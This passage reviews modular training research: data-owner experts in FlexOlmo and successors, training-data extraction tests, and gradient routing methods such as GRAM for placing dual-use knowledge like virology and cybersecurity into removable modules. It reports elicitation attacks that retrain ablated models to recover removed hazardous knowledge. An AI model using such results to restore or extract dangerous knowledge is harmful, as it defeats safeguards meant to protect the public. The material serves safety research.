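Before any router tuning, an owner's data has changed only the owner's own expert and router vector. If the operator deletes both, the remaining weights are exactly what they would have been if the owner had never taken part. This assurance doesn't depend on testing what the model retains. Deleting an adapter in AdapterSwap gives the same assurance, which is stronger than DEMix or the hierarchical bank can give.

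But the guarantee covers only the owner's copy of the data. Shi and colleagues took their news articles and public text from the same web crawl and separated them with a classifier. A real newspaper would have less control over what the public model was trained on. If a forum post quotes an article, or a second newspaper contributes the same agency story, the model can retain the content after the first newspaper withdraws its module.

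Router tuning slightly weakens the guarantee. It uses only public documents, but the owner's private data determined which ones to use, and training on them adjusted every owner's row. After a withdrawal, a strict operator would repeat the tuning without the documents selected using the departing owner's data, or skip tuning altogether and lose about one point.

Withdrawing an expert also requires the operator to control its copies. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) says contributors can deactivate their data at any time. That is possible on a server that one organisation runs. If the owner has let others download its expert, deleting the original does not remove their copies.

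Ai2 also promises contributors attribution whenever the model uses their data. The router records which experts acted on each token, so an operator could credit an owner. But this record can't identify the document behind an answer, and the public expert is often active at the same time.

Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert, which lowered the score for writing news and barely changed scores on unrelated tasks. This shows that an owner can withdraw an expert without damaging the rest of the model, but it is weak evidence about whether the model lost the expert's knowledge. In the news test, the model continues a short article, and another language model grades the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency. These grades don't measure whether the model retains knowledge of the events. The score also had little room to fall, because all seven private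 experts together had raised it only from 76.0 to 80.7.

### Can someone recover the data from the module?

An owner who shares an expert shares weights trained on its documents, and language models can sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the maths dataset. They chose that dataset because its expert had trained on the data three times and so was more likely to have memorised it. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

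| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the maths data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |
| Maths expert alone | 1.6% |
| A model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset | 60% |

The first row is above zero because some documents are so predictable that a model can complete them without having been trained on them. The last row shows that the attack works when there is a lot to find.

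For an owner deciding whether to take part, 1.6% is probably the more relevant figure, because anyone who holds the merged model's weights can switch off the other experts and query one alone. In a collection of a million documents, 1.6% would be 16,000. That may be acceptable for web pages about maths, but it would not be for medical records. The test also counts only near-exact copies and assumes that the attacker already has the start of each document. It doesn't measure whether someone could learn a patient's diagnosis by asking a question.

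Shi and colleagues advise owners with private or sensitive data to use differentially private training. This method usually caps each document's influence on the weights and adds random noise, which puts a mathematical bound on what the weights can reveal about any single document. Each owner can decide separately whether to use it. The noise usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how much the method would reduce an expert's usefulness.

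The router vector can leak information too. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, point out that FlexOlmo computes it as an average over private documents, and they dilute the average with public ones. With N private and m public documents, their vector is

r = N/(N + m) × (private average) + m/(N + m) × (public average)

They argue that an attacker who doesn't know N can't recover the private average. This protection seems weak, because with 9,500 private documents and the 500 public ones they use, the private average still makes up 95% of the vector. But an average over thousands of documents mainly reveals their subject, which the owner has usually announced anyway, so the expert's weights are the greater risk.

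### Choosing better stand-ins

Jiang and colleagues' main concern is the public documents that train the router. FlexOlmo picks those most similar to the owner's data, which can produce many near-copies of one another. MetaMoE picks a set S that maximises

2 Σ log gᵢ + log det(L_S)

Here gᵢ measures how closely public document i resembles the private data, and L_S is a table of similarities between the chosen documents. For two documents with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9 and 0.96 when the similarity is 0.2, so the formula favours documents that resemble the owner's data but not each other. MetaMoE trains each expert on its stand-ins and the private data, and its router uses the whole text as well as the current token.

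Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with three simulated owners, each holding a set of common-sense questions. MetaMoE scored 81.6%, FlexOlmo 77.5% and a model trained on all the data together 81.3%. Changing only the stand-ins, to better ones, raised FlexOlmo's score to 79.8%.

Averaging the three experts' weights scored 80.5%, which also beats FlexOlmo. In Shi and colleagues' four-expert test, however, averaging scored 39.6 and FlexOlmo 47.8. The results probably differ because Shi and colleagues' experts had diverged more from one another. Jiang and colleagues trained small LoRA updates on three similar question sets, while Shi and colleagues trained full experts on billions of tokens of code, maths and textbooks. An owner whose data resembles the other owners' data may not need FlexOlmo.

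### Later designs and the first users

FlexOlmo's experts learn from raw text. Most models are then trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) tried to build experts for this stage and found that freezing all the shared layers made the experts much worse. Their method, BAR, unfreezes the shared layers step by step. It then averages the different versions of those layers and trains a router on 5% of the instruction data from every domain.

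With experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, BAR scored 49.1 on average. A model that repeated the later training on all the data at once scored 47.8, and one that also repeated the middle stage of training scored 50.5. BAR's experts can also be added one at a time. The average rose from 38.9 with the maths expert alone to 42.3, 46.5 and then 49.1 as Morrison and colleagues added the other three.

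BAR gives up FlexOlmo's guarantee. Its shared layers contain an average of what was learned from every domain, so deleting one expert leaves part of its influence behind. The router also needs a sample of each owner's data. BAR suits a single developer who wants to upgrade one skill at a time. Its experts add skills rather than facts, and the score on knowledge tests was 28.5 before the four experts were added and 28.4 after.

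*EMO* (2026) lets experts develop their own subjects during training instead of fixing them in advance. For each training document, the router averages its scores for each expert over all the tokens, picks the experts with the highest averages, and uses only those experts for the whole document. According to Ai2's announcement, *EMO* (2026), an operator can run 12.5% of the experts on a given task and keep nearly the full model's performance. But the experts train together on pooled data, so a data owner can't identify an expert that holds only its documents. A developer who holds all the data and wants to choose where the model stores what it learns can use gradient routing, which the next section explains.

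Size is the most practical obstacle to adding many owners, because each FlexOlmo expert has 4.3 billion weights. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrink the experts after training. They subtract the public expert's weights from the private expert's and keep only a low-rank approximation of the difference, which works like a LoRA adapter on the public expert. Their best mixture of a public expert and six private ones has 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion, and its average score across six groups of tests was higher than the full-size version's (47.2 against 45.5). They chose each expert's rank using one of those groups, which favours the smaller model a little.

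Surprisingly, a low-rank approximation can outperform the full-size expert it is made from. This may be because full-size experts lose general ability as they specialise, and the approximation carries over less of that loss. Pirchert and colleagues found that MMLU scores typically peaked at rank 4, while scores on BBH's reasoning problems peaked at about rank 2,900. They conclude that knowledge needs less capacity than reasoning.

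Another reading is that the tests cover little of what the experts learned. In the best mixture, the news expert has rank 1 and is 99.96% smaller than the original. An expert that small seems unlikely to hold the contents of 50 billion tokens of news, and none of the tests covered news. An owner who wants its facts in the model would need to test for them before accepting such a small expert.

FlexMoRE comes from Danish Foundation Models, which develops open models for Danish and is the project closest to putting FlexOlmo to real use. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how the project started from FlexOlmo. Danish hospitals, universities and public agencies hold text that they can't share, so the project wants them to train experts separately. Users would then download only the experts for the languages and subjects they need and run the combined model on their own machines. The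 project's published tests, however, used six of Ai2's seven simulated data owners and no data from Danish institutions. The project couldn't include the seventh owner, which held educational text, because its expert isn't publicly available.

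## How can sensitive knowledge be trained into a removable module?

FlexOlmo suits data owners who can't pool their documents. A developer with all its data in one place has a different problem, because some of what a model learns is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or for harm. For example, knowledge of virology can help a laboratory design a vaccine or an attacker design a pathogen. The developer may want to offer that knowledge only to vetted researchers.

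The most dependable method is data filtering, in which the developer removes sensitive documents, such as virology papers, before training. But each filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer who wanted every combination of four sensitive subjects would have to train 16 models. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests costs much less, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and users sometimes find prompts that get past the refusals. A third approach trains a single network on all the data and directs what it learns about each sensitive subject into weights that the developer can later switch off.

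### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which weights each piece of training text can change. A training program computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. Suppose v is a value somewhere in the network and the network computes the values u directly from it. Gradient routing changes the usual rule to

∂L/∂v = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ × (∂L/∂u) × (∂u/∂v)

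The developer chooses the multipliers α separately for each piece of training data. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary training. Setting one to 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. The multipliers don't change the forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, so the network can use all its weights to predict a virology paper while training on it updates only some of them.

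Cloud and colleagues make knowledge removable by adding neurons to some layers, routing sensitive text to those neurons during training, and deleting them afterwards. They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, where any story containing a word such as "tree" or "forest" counted as sensitive. When some of those stories were unlabelled, deleting the neurons removed more knowledge than data filtering did, because filtering leaves unlabelled stories in the training data. However, the model performed worse on all other stories, and its performance fell further as the researchers routed more text.

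The early method proved rough in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights. The researchers routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The researchers then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to restore the biology by training on two biology documents. The loss stayed 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so some of the biology was harder to recover than general ability, though the difference was modest.

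### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and called the new version selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the sensitive subject and sort the training text into three groups.

| Label on the text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | All | Reserved weights only |
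| Ordinary | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The training in the second row prepares the network for the removal of its reserved weights by teaching it to work without them. The training in the first row also differs from the earlier method of Cloud and colleagues, which blocked gradients at the values passing through the network. This disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let some general weights change. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient as usual, then discard those for the general weights.

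They tested this by training a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and then removing the Spanish. To imitate a poor classifier, they left some Spanish stories in the uncertain group and measured how much Spanish leaked into the general weights. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model knew as much Spanish after removal as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled total. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models are tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English.

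Biology in Wikipedia is a more realistic target, because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain a lot of biology. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer, plus one of the 32 attention heads, for biology. They compared this method, gradient masking, with a weak filter that left out the biology articles and a strict filter that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also slowed general learning by 5% to 6%.

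The researchers then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model with nothing removed. This took only 50 steps for RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. It took 325 steps for the weak filter and 350 for both the strict filter and gradient masking. The gradient-masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it started out slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models of equal general performance, its relearning curve was close to the weak filter's, which suggests that gradient masking is about as durable as filtering.

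### How GRAM trains several modules at once

Selective gradient masking gives the developer two versions of a model, with one subject present or absent. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend it to several subjects. Their method, published in July 2026, is gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It puts small extra MLPs beside the usual one in every layer, with one for each sensitive subject, and adds up their outputs:

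h_out = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

Here h is the layer's input, E₁ is the ordinary MLP and the other Es are the modules. Each m is a switch that equals 0 or 1, and m₁ is always 1. The ordinary MLP, the attention layers and everything else the subjects share make up the core, which is GRAM's base model. If E₂ is the virology module, setting m₂ to 0 in every layer ablates it. GRAM has no learned router. Labels on the text determine the switches during training, and the operator sets them afterwards.

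Training uses two kinds of batch:

| Batch | What makes the prediction | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Core (general text) | The core and, with probability p_cr, one module picked at random | Everything that took part |
| Auxiliary (for example, virology) | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core with probability p_as |

The first probability, p_as, is the auxiliary spread. At 0, the core never learns from sensitive text, and at 1 it learns from all of it, which leaves the module little to hold on its own. At 0.5, given 1,000 batches of virology, the module learns from all 1,000 and the core from about 500. Some sharing is useful because virology papers also contain grammar, statistics and general biology that the core needs.

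The second probability, p_cr (core robustness), sets how often a module takes part in predicting general text during training. If modules never took part, the core would perform well alone but worse when an operator switched a module on. If a module always took part, the core would come to rely on having one. An intermediate value trains the core to work both with and without a module.

### The compute ratio

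Roland and colleagues measure knowledge through the loss on held-out text, but raw losses are hard to compare. Virology papers and computer code differ in how predictable they are, and each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last. The researchers therefore convert every loss into an amount of training. They take an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data, as the baseline and define

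compute ratio = (steps the baseline needed to reach this model's loss) / (steps the baseline needed to reach its own final loss)

To find the steps, they fit a curve to the baseline's loss during training, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), and solve it for s.

In an invented example, A is 8, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the baseline's loss on virology papers is 8 × 10,000^(−0.1), or 3.18. A GRAM model with its virology module off has a loss of 3.40. The baseline reached that loss after (8/3.40)^10, or about 5,200, steps, so the compute ratio is 0.52. The GRAM model's loss is only 7% higher than the baseline's, but it predicts virology papers only as well as the baseline did about halfway through training.

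A ratio of 0.52 is best compared with the score of a filtered model. Much of any scientific paper is ordinary English and general science, so even a model that never trained on virology scores well above zero. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that half the virology is left.

### Switching story topics on and off

The first test used a model with 26 million weights and two million machine-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each got a module, and the other 44 formed the core data. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models, one on the core stories alone and four on the core stories plus one topic each.

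The last column in the results comes from an elicitation test, which measures how easily removed knowledge returns after a little more training. This test used 75 training steps on 128 short passages from each forgotten topic.

| Method | Core stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
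| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes within about two hundredths of filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. MaxEnt, which further trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens on the unwanted text, seemed to remove a little of the knowledge, but later retraining brought back almost all of what it had removed.

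Samples of the model's writing show the change in content. One story opens with a boy, Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. In GRAM's continuation with the alien module on, Samuel meets a small glowing alien. With the module off, he sees tiny robots working in the fields. The story is still coherent, but the whirring no longer leads to a spaceship.

Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the score on core stories from 0.90 to 0.97 and on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also raised the score on forgotten topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and retraining then raised that score to 0.97. So with p_as at 1, an attacker could quickly restore nearly all the knowledge that deleting a module removes.

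The effect of p_cr is less consistent. With p_cr at 0, the model scored 0.98 on core stories with all modules off but only 0.87 with one module on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At 1, the score with all modules off dropped to 0.79 because the core depended on the modules. Roland and colleagues recommend a p_as of 0.3 to 0.5 and a p_cr of 0.2 to 0.5.

They also raised the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of auxiliary text fixed. Retained topics stayed at about 0.9 and forgotten ones between 0.65 and 0.74, so the two groups remained separate, although forgetting weakened slightly as each topic's share of the text shrank.

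### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Children's stories hold few facts, so the main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, mostly educational web pages and program code. Another 160 million tokens, 1% as many, came in equal parts from four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which isn't dangerous, stands in for specialised code such as a company's private software.

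Three of the four subjects consist mainly of scientific papers, so a model could score better on them simply by learning how papers look. To prevent this, the researchers included papers on general subjects in the core data and processed them the same way. A higher score with the virology module on should therefore reflect knowledge of virology rather than familiarity with features such as the layout of references.

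Each module had 49 million weights and was a tenth as wide as the core's MLPs. The researchers tested five profiles: the core alone and the core with each of the four modules in turn. Averaged over these profiles, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, the retained subject and the forgotten subjects, but filtering needed five times as much training.

The elicitation test was also stricter than in the story experiment. The attacker had 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, from each forgotten subject and could train the model on them up to 200 times. Roland and colleagues counted the best result the attacker reached at any point. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The attacker's budget was still small, at 1.3% of the tokens the model was originally trained on for each subject. The researchers expect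 that anyone with much more text or computation could recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

A module can also be partly on. Raising the virology switch gradually from 0 to 1 steadily increased the virology score to 0.98, while the general-text score stayed flat. An operator could in principle give a user weaker access to a subject instead of none, though nobody has tested what a half-strength virology module would let a user do.

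In this experiment, LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM for the same total amount of training, both in scores on general, retained and forgotten text and in resistance to elicitation. The researchers trained a model on the core data only, froze it, and then trained one adapter for each sensitive subject, with some general text mixed in. In a smaller test, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the separately trained modules as small MLPs. The type of module made little difference to the scores, and less than the training procedure did.

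When every document has a correct label, the adapters seem the better choice. Their base model has never trained on the sensitive text, so deleting the adapters gives back exactly the filtered model. FlexOlmo offers the same kind of guarantee to a data owner who leaves. GRAM lacks this guarantee because its core learned from half of the sensitive batches in this experiment. A developer can also add adapters to an existing filtered model, whereas GRAM has to be part of the original training run.

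Roland and colleagues point out that the test suited LoRA because each adapter had little text to learn. They suspect adapters would struggle with much larger amounts. They also found that GRAM's modules work better than adapters when an operator switches on several at once.

### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training text in proportion. They tested only the profile that keeps virology and forgets the other three subjects. They trained each model below 2 billion weights three times but had the resources for only one run each at 2 billion and 5 billion, so the results for the largest models are the least certain.

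GRAM and the adapters both stayed close to filtering at every model size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on forgotten subjects fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by getting better at English, which the core data also teaches. A larger model is already good at English and learns more physics from the papers, so it loses more when it can't train on them.

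This trend is relative to a baseline that is itself improving. Roland and colleagues say in their summary of the work that bigger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about what an attacker could do with an ablated model needs to know its absolute ability, which the compute ratio doesn't measure.

Knowledge was also harder to elicit in larger models, but the test was weaker for them. The attacker had half a million tokens per subject at every model size, which was about 22% of the original training text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who wanted to restore the knowledge in a large model would presumably collect more text.

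GRAM's virology score jumped above the trend at 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in their own procedure. To save memory, training programs process several small batches and add up the gradients before changing any weights. At smaller sizes, every small batch in such a group had to follow the same routing, which weakened the modules, so the researchers compensated by showing GRAM the sensitive text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they fixed the problem by letting the routing differ between small batches and controlling the gradients for each one separately, but they kept the extra exposure. They believe the correct score would be close to those of filtering and the adapters.

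The researchers compared the old and new procedures for grouping batches on a model with 200 million weights, without the extra exposure. Under the old procedure, GRAM scored 0.75 on a subject with its module on and 0.70 with it off, so the module did almost nothing. Under the new one, it scored 1.11 and 0.69. These are single runs, but they suggest that a developer could follow GRAM's design correctly and still get useless modules because of how the program groups its batches.

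### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also removed knowledge better than both filtering and LoRA adapters when the labels were incomplete. Real training sets contain too much text for people to check, and classifiers that need little compute miss a lot. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from a random half of the data and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the core learned from unlabelled virology papers. GRAM used and updated every part of the network on unlabelled batches.

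With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. If deleting the modules had simply broken the model, the general score should have fallen much further.

It isn't obvious why this works, because nothing stops the core from learning from an unlabelled virology paper. Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that they call absorption, which has three steps:

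1. Labelled virology papers build useful features in the virology module.
2. When an unlabelled virology paper arrives, those features are active too, and they already help to predict it.
3. The remaining error is small, so the gradient gives the core little reason to learn the same thing again.

The effect can reach beyond the exact text a developer routes. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single position in the model's vectors. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

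Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly. They turned off all the masks in a trained model and measured how strongly each kind of text would change each group of weights. Spanish stories would change the reserved weights much more than English ones would, as absorption predicts, but both languages would change the general weights by similar amounts. The size of a change doesn't show what the weights learn from it, so the low leakage of Spanish is better evidence of absorption than this measurement. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether absorption explains GRAM's result and list it as an open question.

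The labels in their experiment were also missing at random. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a discussion of viruses on a farming forum, which may not resemble the labelled papers enough to activate the module. Absorption would then be weaker, and the core would learn more. The researchers want to study this next. An operator would need the answer before relying on GRAM with an imperfect classifier.

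### Does strict separation harm the model?

Other researchers have doubted that gradient masking can work without damaging a model. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studied text that a model learns word for word because it appears many times in the training data. The researchers repeated 100 children's stories 128 times among 20,000 others. They used a version of Cloud and colleagues' method that let the repeated stories change only one group of MLP neurons and all other stories change only the rest.

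Confining the memorised text to known neurons wasn't enough to make it cleanly removable. Even with all its neurons in place, the masked model was worse at predicting new stories than an ordinary model, because its general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on.

The second problem arises because the memorisation neurons stay active while the rest of the network learns. In a simplified layer, the output is the sum of a general part and a memorisation part, f = g + m. During training on ordinary text with the correct answer y, the general part learns to reduce the remaining error, y − g − m, so it settles near y − m. If y is 10 and the memorisation neurons add 2, the general part learns to supply 8. Deleting the memorisation neurons then leaves an output of 8 instead of 10. Ghosal and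 colleagues call this co-adaptation.

Their remedy, called memorization sinks, works without blocking gradients. In their main test, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and learn from every story. The rest form a pool of sinks, and each story activates a fixed selection of about a third of them, computed from the story's identification number. The shared neurons accumulate what many stories have in common, because each story reinforces it. The exact wording of a story accumulates in its own sinks, which other stories disturb less often, just as unrelated text rarely disturbs the finer blocks of the hierarchical bank. Once the sinks can predict the story, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from, much as in absorption. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on any particular sinks, because the selection differs from story to story.

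With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new text. Much of the memorised text therefore remained, and a developer who needs a dangerous subject gone would want more thorough removal. The method also needs consistent labels. It tolerated errors in 10% of the identification numbers but worked much less well when 50% were wrong.

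GRAM seems to avoid both problems that Ghosal and colleagues found, but in a different way. Its auxiliary spread lets the core learn from some of the sensitive text, so the core can still learn about language in general from that text. With p_cr at 0.2, as in the 800-million-weight experiment, four out of five core batches run with every module off, so in the simplified example the core has to learn to supply 10 by itself. When p_cr was 1, GRAM's core score collapsed to 0.79, which looks like co-adaptation returning because the core never trained alone.

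The amount of routed text probably matters as well. Sensitive subjects made up 1% of the data in GRAM's main experiment, so the core lost little by skipping some of it. In the story tests by Cloud and colleagues, the share was 20%, and general performance suffered. A developer who wanted a module for a subject as broad as biology should expect a larger loss in general performance than Roland and colleagues saw.

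Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, have since applied the sinks to sources of knowledge. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and gave each of its 6 million articles its own set of 100 sink neurons from a pool of 8,000 in every layer. When they replaced a target article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model mostly lost facts that appeared only in the target article. It kept facts that other articles also mention, as did a model retrained without the target article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

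GRAM needs a separate module for each source, so it couldn't handle sources as small as single articles. But when articles share a pool of sink neurons, deleting one article's sinks permanently would also remove a little of what the model learned from many others, since each sink neuron serves about 1.25% of the articles, or some 75,000. The experiments changed only which sinks were active and left the weights in place, so anyone who downloaded the weights could switch the article's sinks back on.

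Roland and colleagues argue that holding gradients back from the core, as GRAM does, should isolate a subject better than sinks can. Ghosal and colleagues argue that isolating sources prevents what is learned from one from helping with the others. That criticism applies fully to strict masking but only partly to GRAM, because GRAM's core does learn from sensitive text. Neither group has compared GRAM and sinks on the same data.

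### What GRAM still lacks

All of GRAM's results measure how well a model predicts text. They don't show whether an ablated model can still answer a virologist's questions or help someone write malicious software, and either ability could change a lot even when loss changes little. The models had also only been pre-trained, and nobody knows whether later training, such as training to follow instructions, would preserve the separation. BAR had to unfreeze its shared layers to build good experts at that stage, which suggests the separation may be hard to preserve.

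Roland and colleagues also warn that GRAM would add complexity that developers may not want. No training method can cleanly separate a dangerous subject from a harmless one when both depend on the same knowledge, or stop a capable model from inferring the knowledge it lacks.

More recent work tries gradient routing on finished models, which would be easier for a developer to adopt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) routes gradients into adapters on a frozen model. The models have up to 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and up to 32 billion in training on examples. The paper targets unwanted behaviour that a model picks up during this later stage. An adapter added this late can't remove virology that the frozen model has already learned.

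The company AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic writes that it has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

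## Do modules work with general skills and with each other?

A knowledge module that has learned its document can still fail in three ways. The model may not use the module's facts when it answers questions, the module may damage the base model's skills, or the model may be unable to connect a fact in one module with a fact in another. Researchers have made the most progress on the first problem and the least on the third.

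### Teaching a model to use its modules

Deep context distillation puts the contents of a document into an adapter but gives the model no practice at a particular task. Caccia and colleagues provide that practice with a second adapter, the knowledge extractor, which they train once per task and then use with any document. For QuALITY, they took 150 documents that came with questions and answers, and trained a document adapter for each. They then froze these adapters and trained a single extractor to answer the questions, loading the matching document adapter each time. In every layer, the model adds a weighted sum of the two adapters to its original weights:

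W′ = W + w_M A_D B_D + w_E A_E B_E

Here A_D B_D is the document adapter and A_E B_E is the extractor. Training sets the two numbers w_M and w_E separately for each layer. The researchers tested the extractor on 115 other documents, whose adapters it had never met. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separately trained extractor for each row:

| What else the model had | QuALITY, no extractor | QuALITY, extractor | NarrativeQA, no extractor | NarrativeQA, extractor |
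|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8 | 39.3 | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| Document adapter | 39.0 | 59.1 | 27.3 | 33.8 |
| Retrieved passages (RAG) | 41.0 | 62.2 | 28.2 | 36.7 |
| Passages and document adapter | 41.1 | 66.3 | 26.4 | 40.8 |

The extractor alone raised the QuALITY score by 11.5 points, even though it held no information about the test documents. It probably learned how to handle multiple-choice questions, since the base model scored barely above guessing. The document adapter alone added 11.2 points. Together they added 31.3 points, far more than the sum of their separate gains, so the document adapters must have held knowledge that the model couldn't use without the extractor. The extractor can't make up for a poor document adapter, though. With document adapters trained by next-token prediction, it scored 40.9, hardly better than with no document adapter.

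Adding a document adapter to RAG without an extractor raised the score by 0.1 points on QuALITY and lowered it by 1.8 points on NarrativeQA. Caccia and colleagues suspect that the adapters interfered because they had never been trained with long prompts. With an extractor, the document adapter added 4.1 points to RAG on both datasets. In another NarrativeQA test, RAG with both the adapter and an extractor scored as well with eight retrieved passages as RAG with only an extractor did with sixteen.

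An extractor trained on one kind of document may also work on another. Caccia and colleagues applied the QuALITY extractor to LongHealth, a set of 400 questions about the records of 20 fictional patients, with the full record in the prompt. Adding the patient's adapter alone lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 75.3%. Adding the extractor as well raised it to 80.3%, so the extractor mainly made up for the accuracy lost by adding the adapter. The extractor without the adapter scored 79.3%, so adding the adapter to the extractor gained one point, or four questions.

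Gains measured with the document in the prompt may not show that an adapter stores facts, because it may only help the model read. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, along with eight questions about the article. With the article in the prompt, its own adapter raised the average F1 score from 50 to 82. A randomly chosen adapter, trained on a different article, gave about 82% of that gain. The researchers then removed the article and asked the model to fill in blanks in sentences about it. On this task, the randomly chosen adapter gave only 2% of the benefit that the article's own adapter gave, an amount they couldn't distinguish from zero.

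Caccia and colleagues' comparison is less exposed to this problem because their RAG system had an extractor that had already learned to answer from passages. But they didn't try loading the wrong document's adapter, so some of the 4.1 points may still come from something other than the document's facts.

*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) trains the task adapter first, freezes it, and then trains each document adapter on top of it. The document adapters then have less need to learn the task themselves, which should reduce duplication when an operator loads several.

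### When a module disturbs existing skills

Adapters can make a model much worse at a task it is already good at. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested this with school maths problems in *Position*, where they urge researchers to pause work on new ways of reusing LoRA adapters. They trained one adapter on the original problems and another on versions with an extra clause, then tested models on versions with two extra clauses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised maths model, solved 68% of these without adapters, 34% with the average of the two adapters, and 27% with Arrow, a router that picks adapters for each token by how well the token's vector lines up with each adapter's main direction. Averaging improved a weak general model's score from 5% to 10%.

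The maths model had learned to solve problems by writing Python code, while the adapters' training examples contained only worked answers in plain language. Chen and colleagues think the adapters suppressed the better method.

Studies disagree about which kind of module does the least harm to general skills. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests, cartridges barely affected general knowledge, while LoRA adapters lowered it considerably. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Should a Document Live* that cartridges lowered performance by 6% across tests of maths, coding, instruction following and general knowledge, and by 13% on coding alone, while LoRA adapters caused no comparable loss. The two studies used different base models, so an operator would have to test modules on its own model.

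Bagherifard, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *GenKnowSub*, try to reduce interference by subtraction. They suspect that every task adapter also picks up general knowledge that the base model already has, and that this surplus gets in the way when a router combines adapters. To estimate it, they train a "general" adapter on 5,000 short pieces of Wikipedia and subtract it from each task adapter:

residual adapter = task adapter − general adapter

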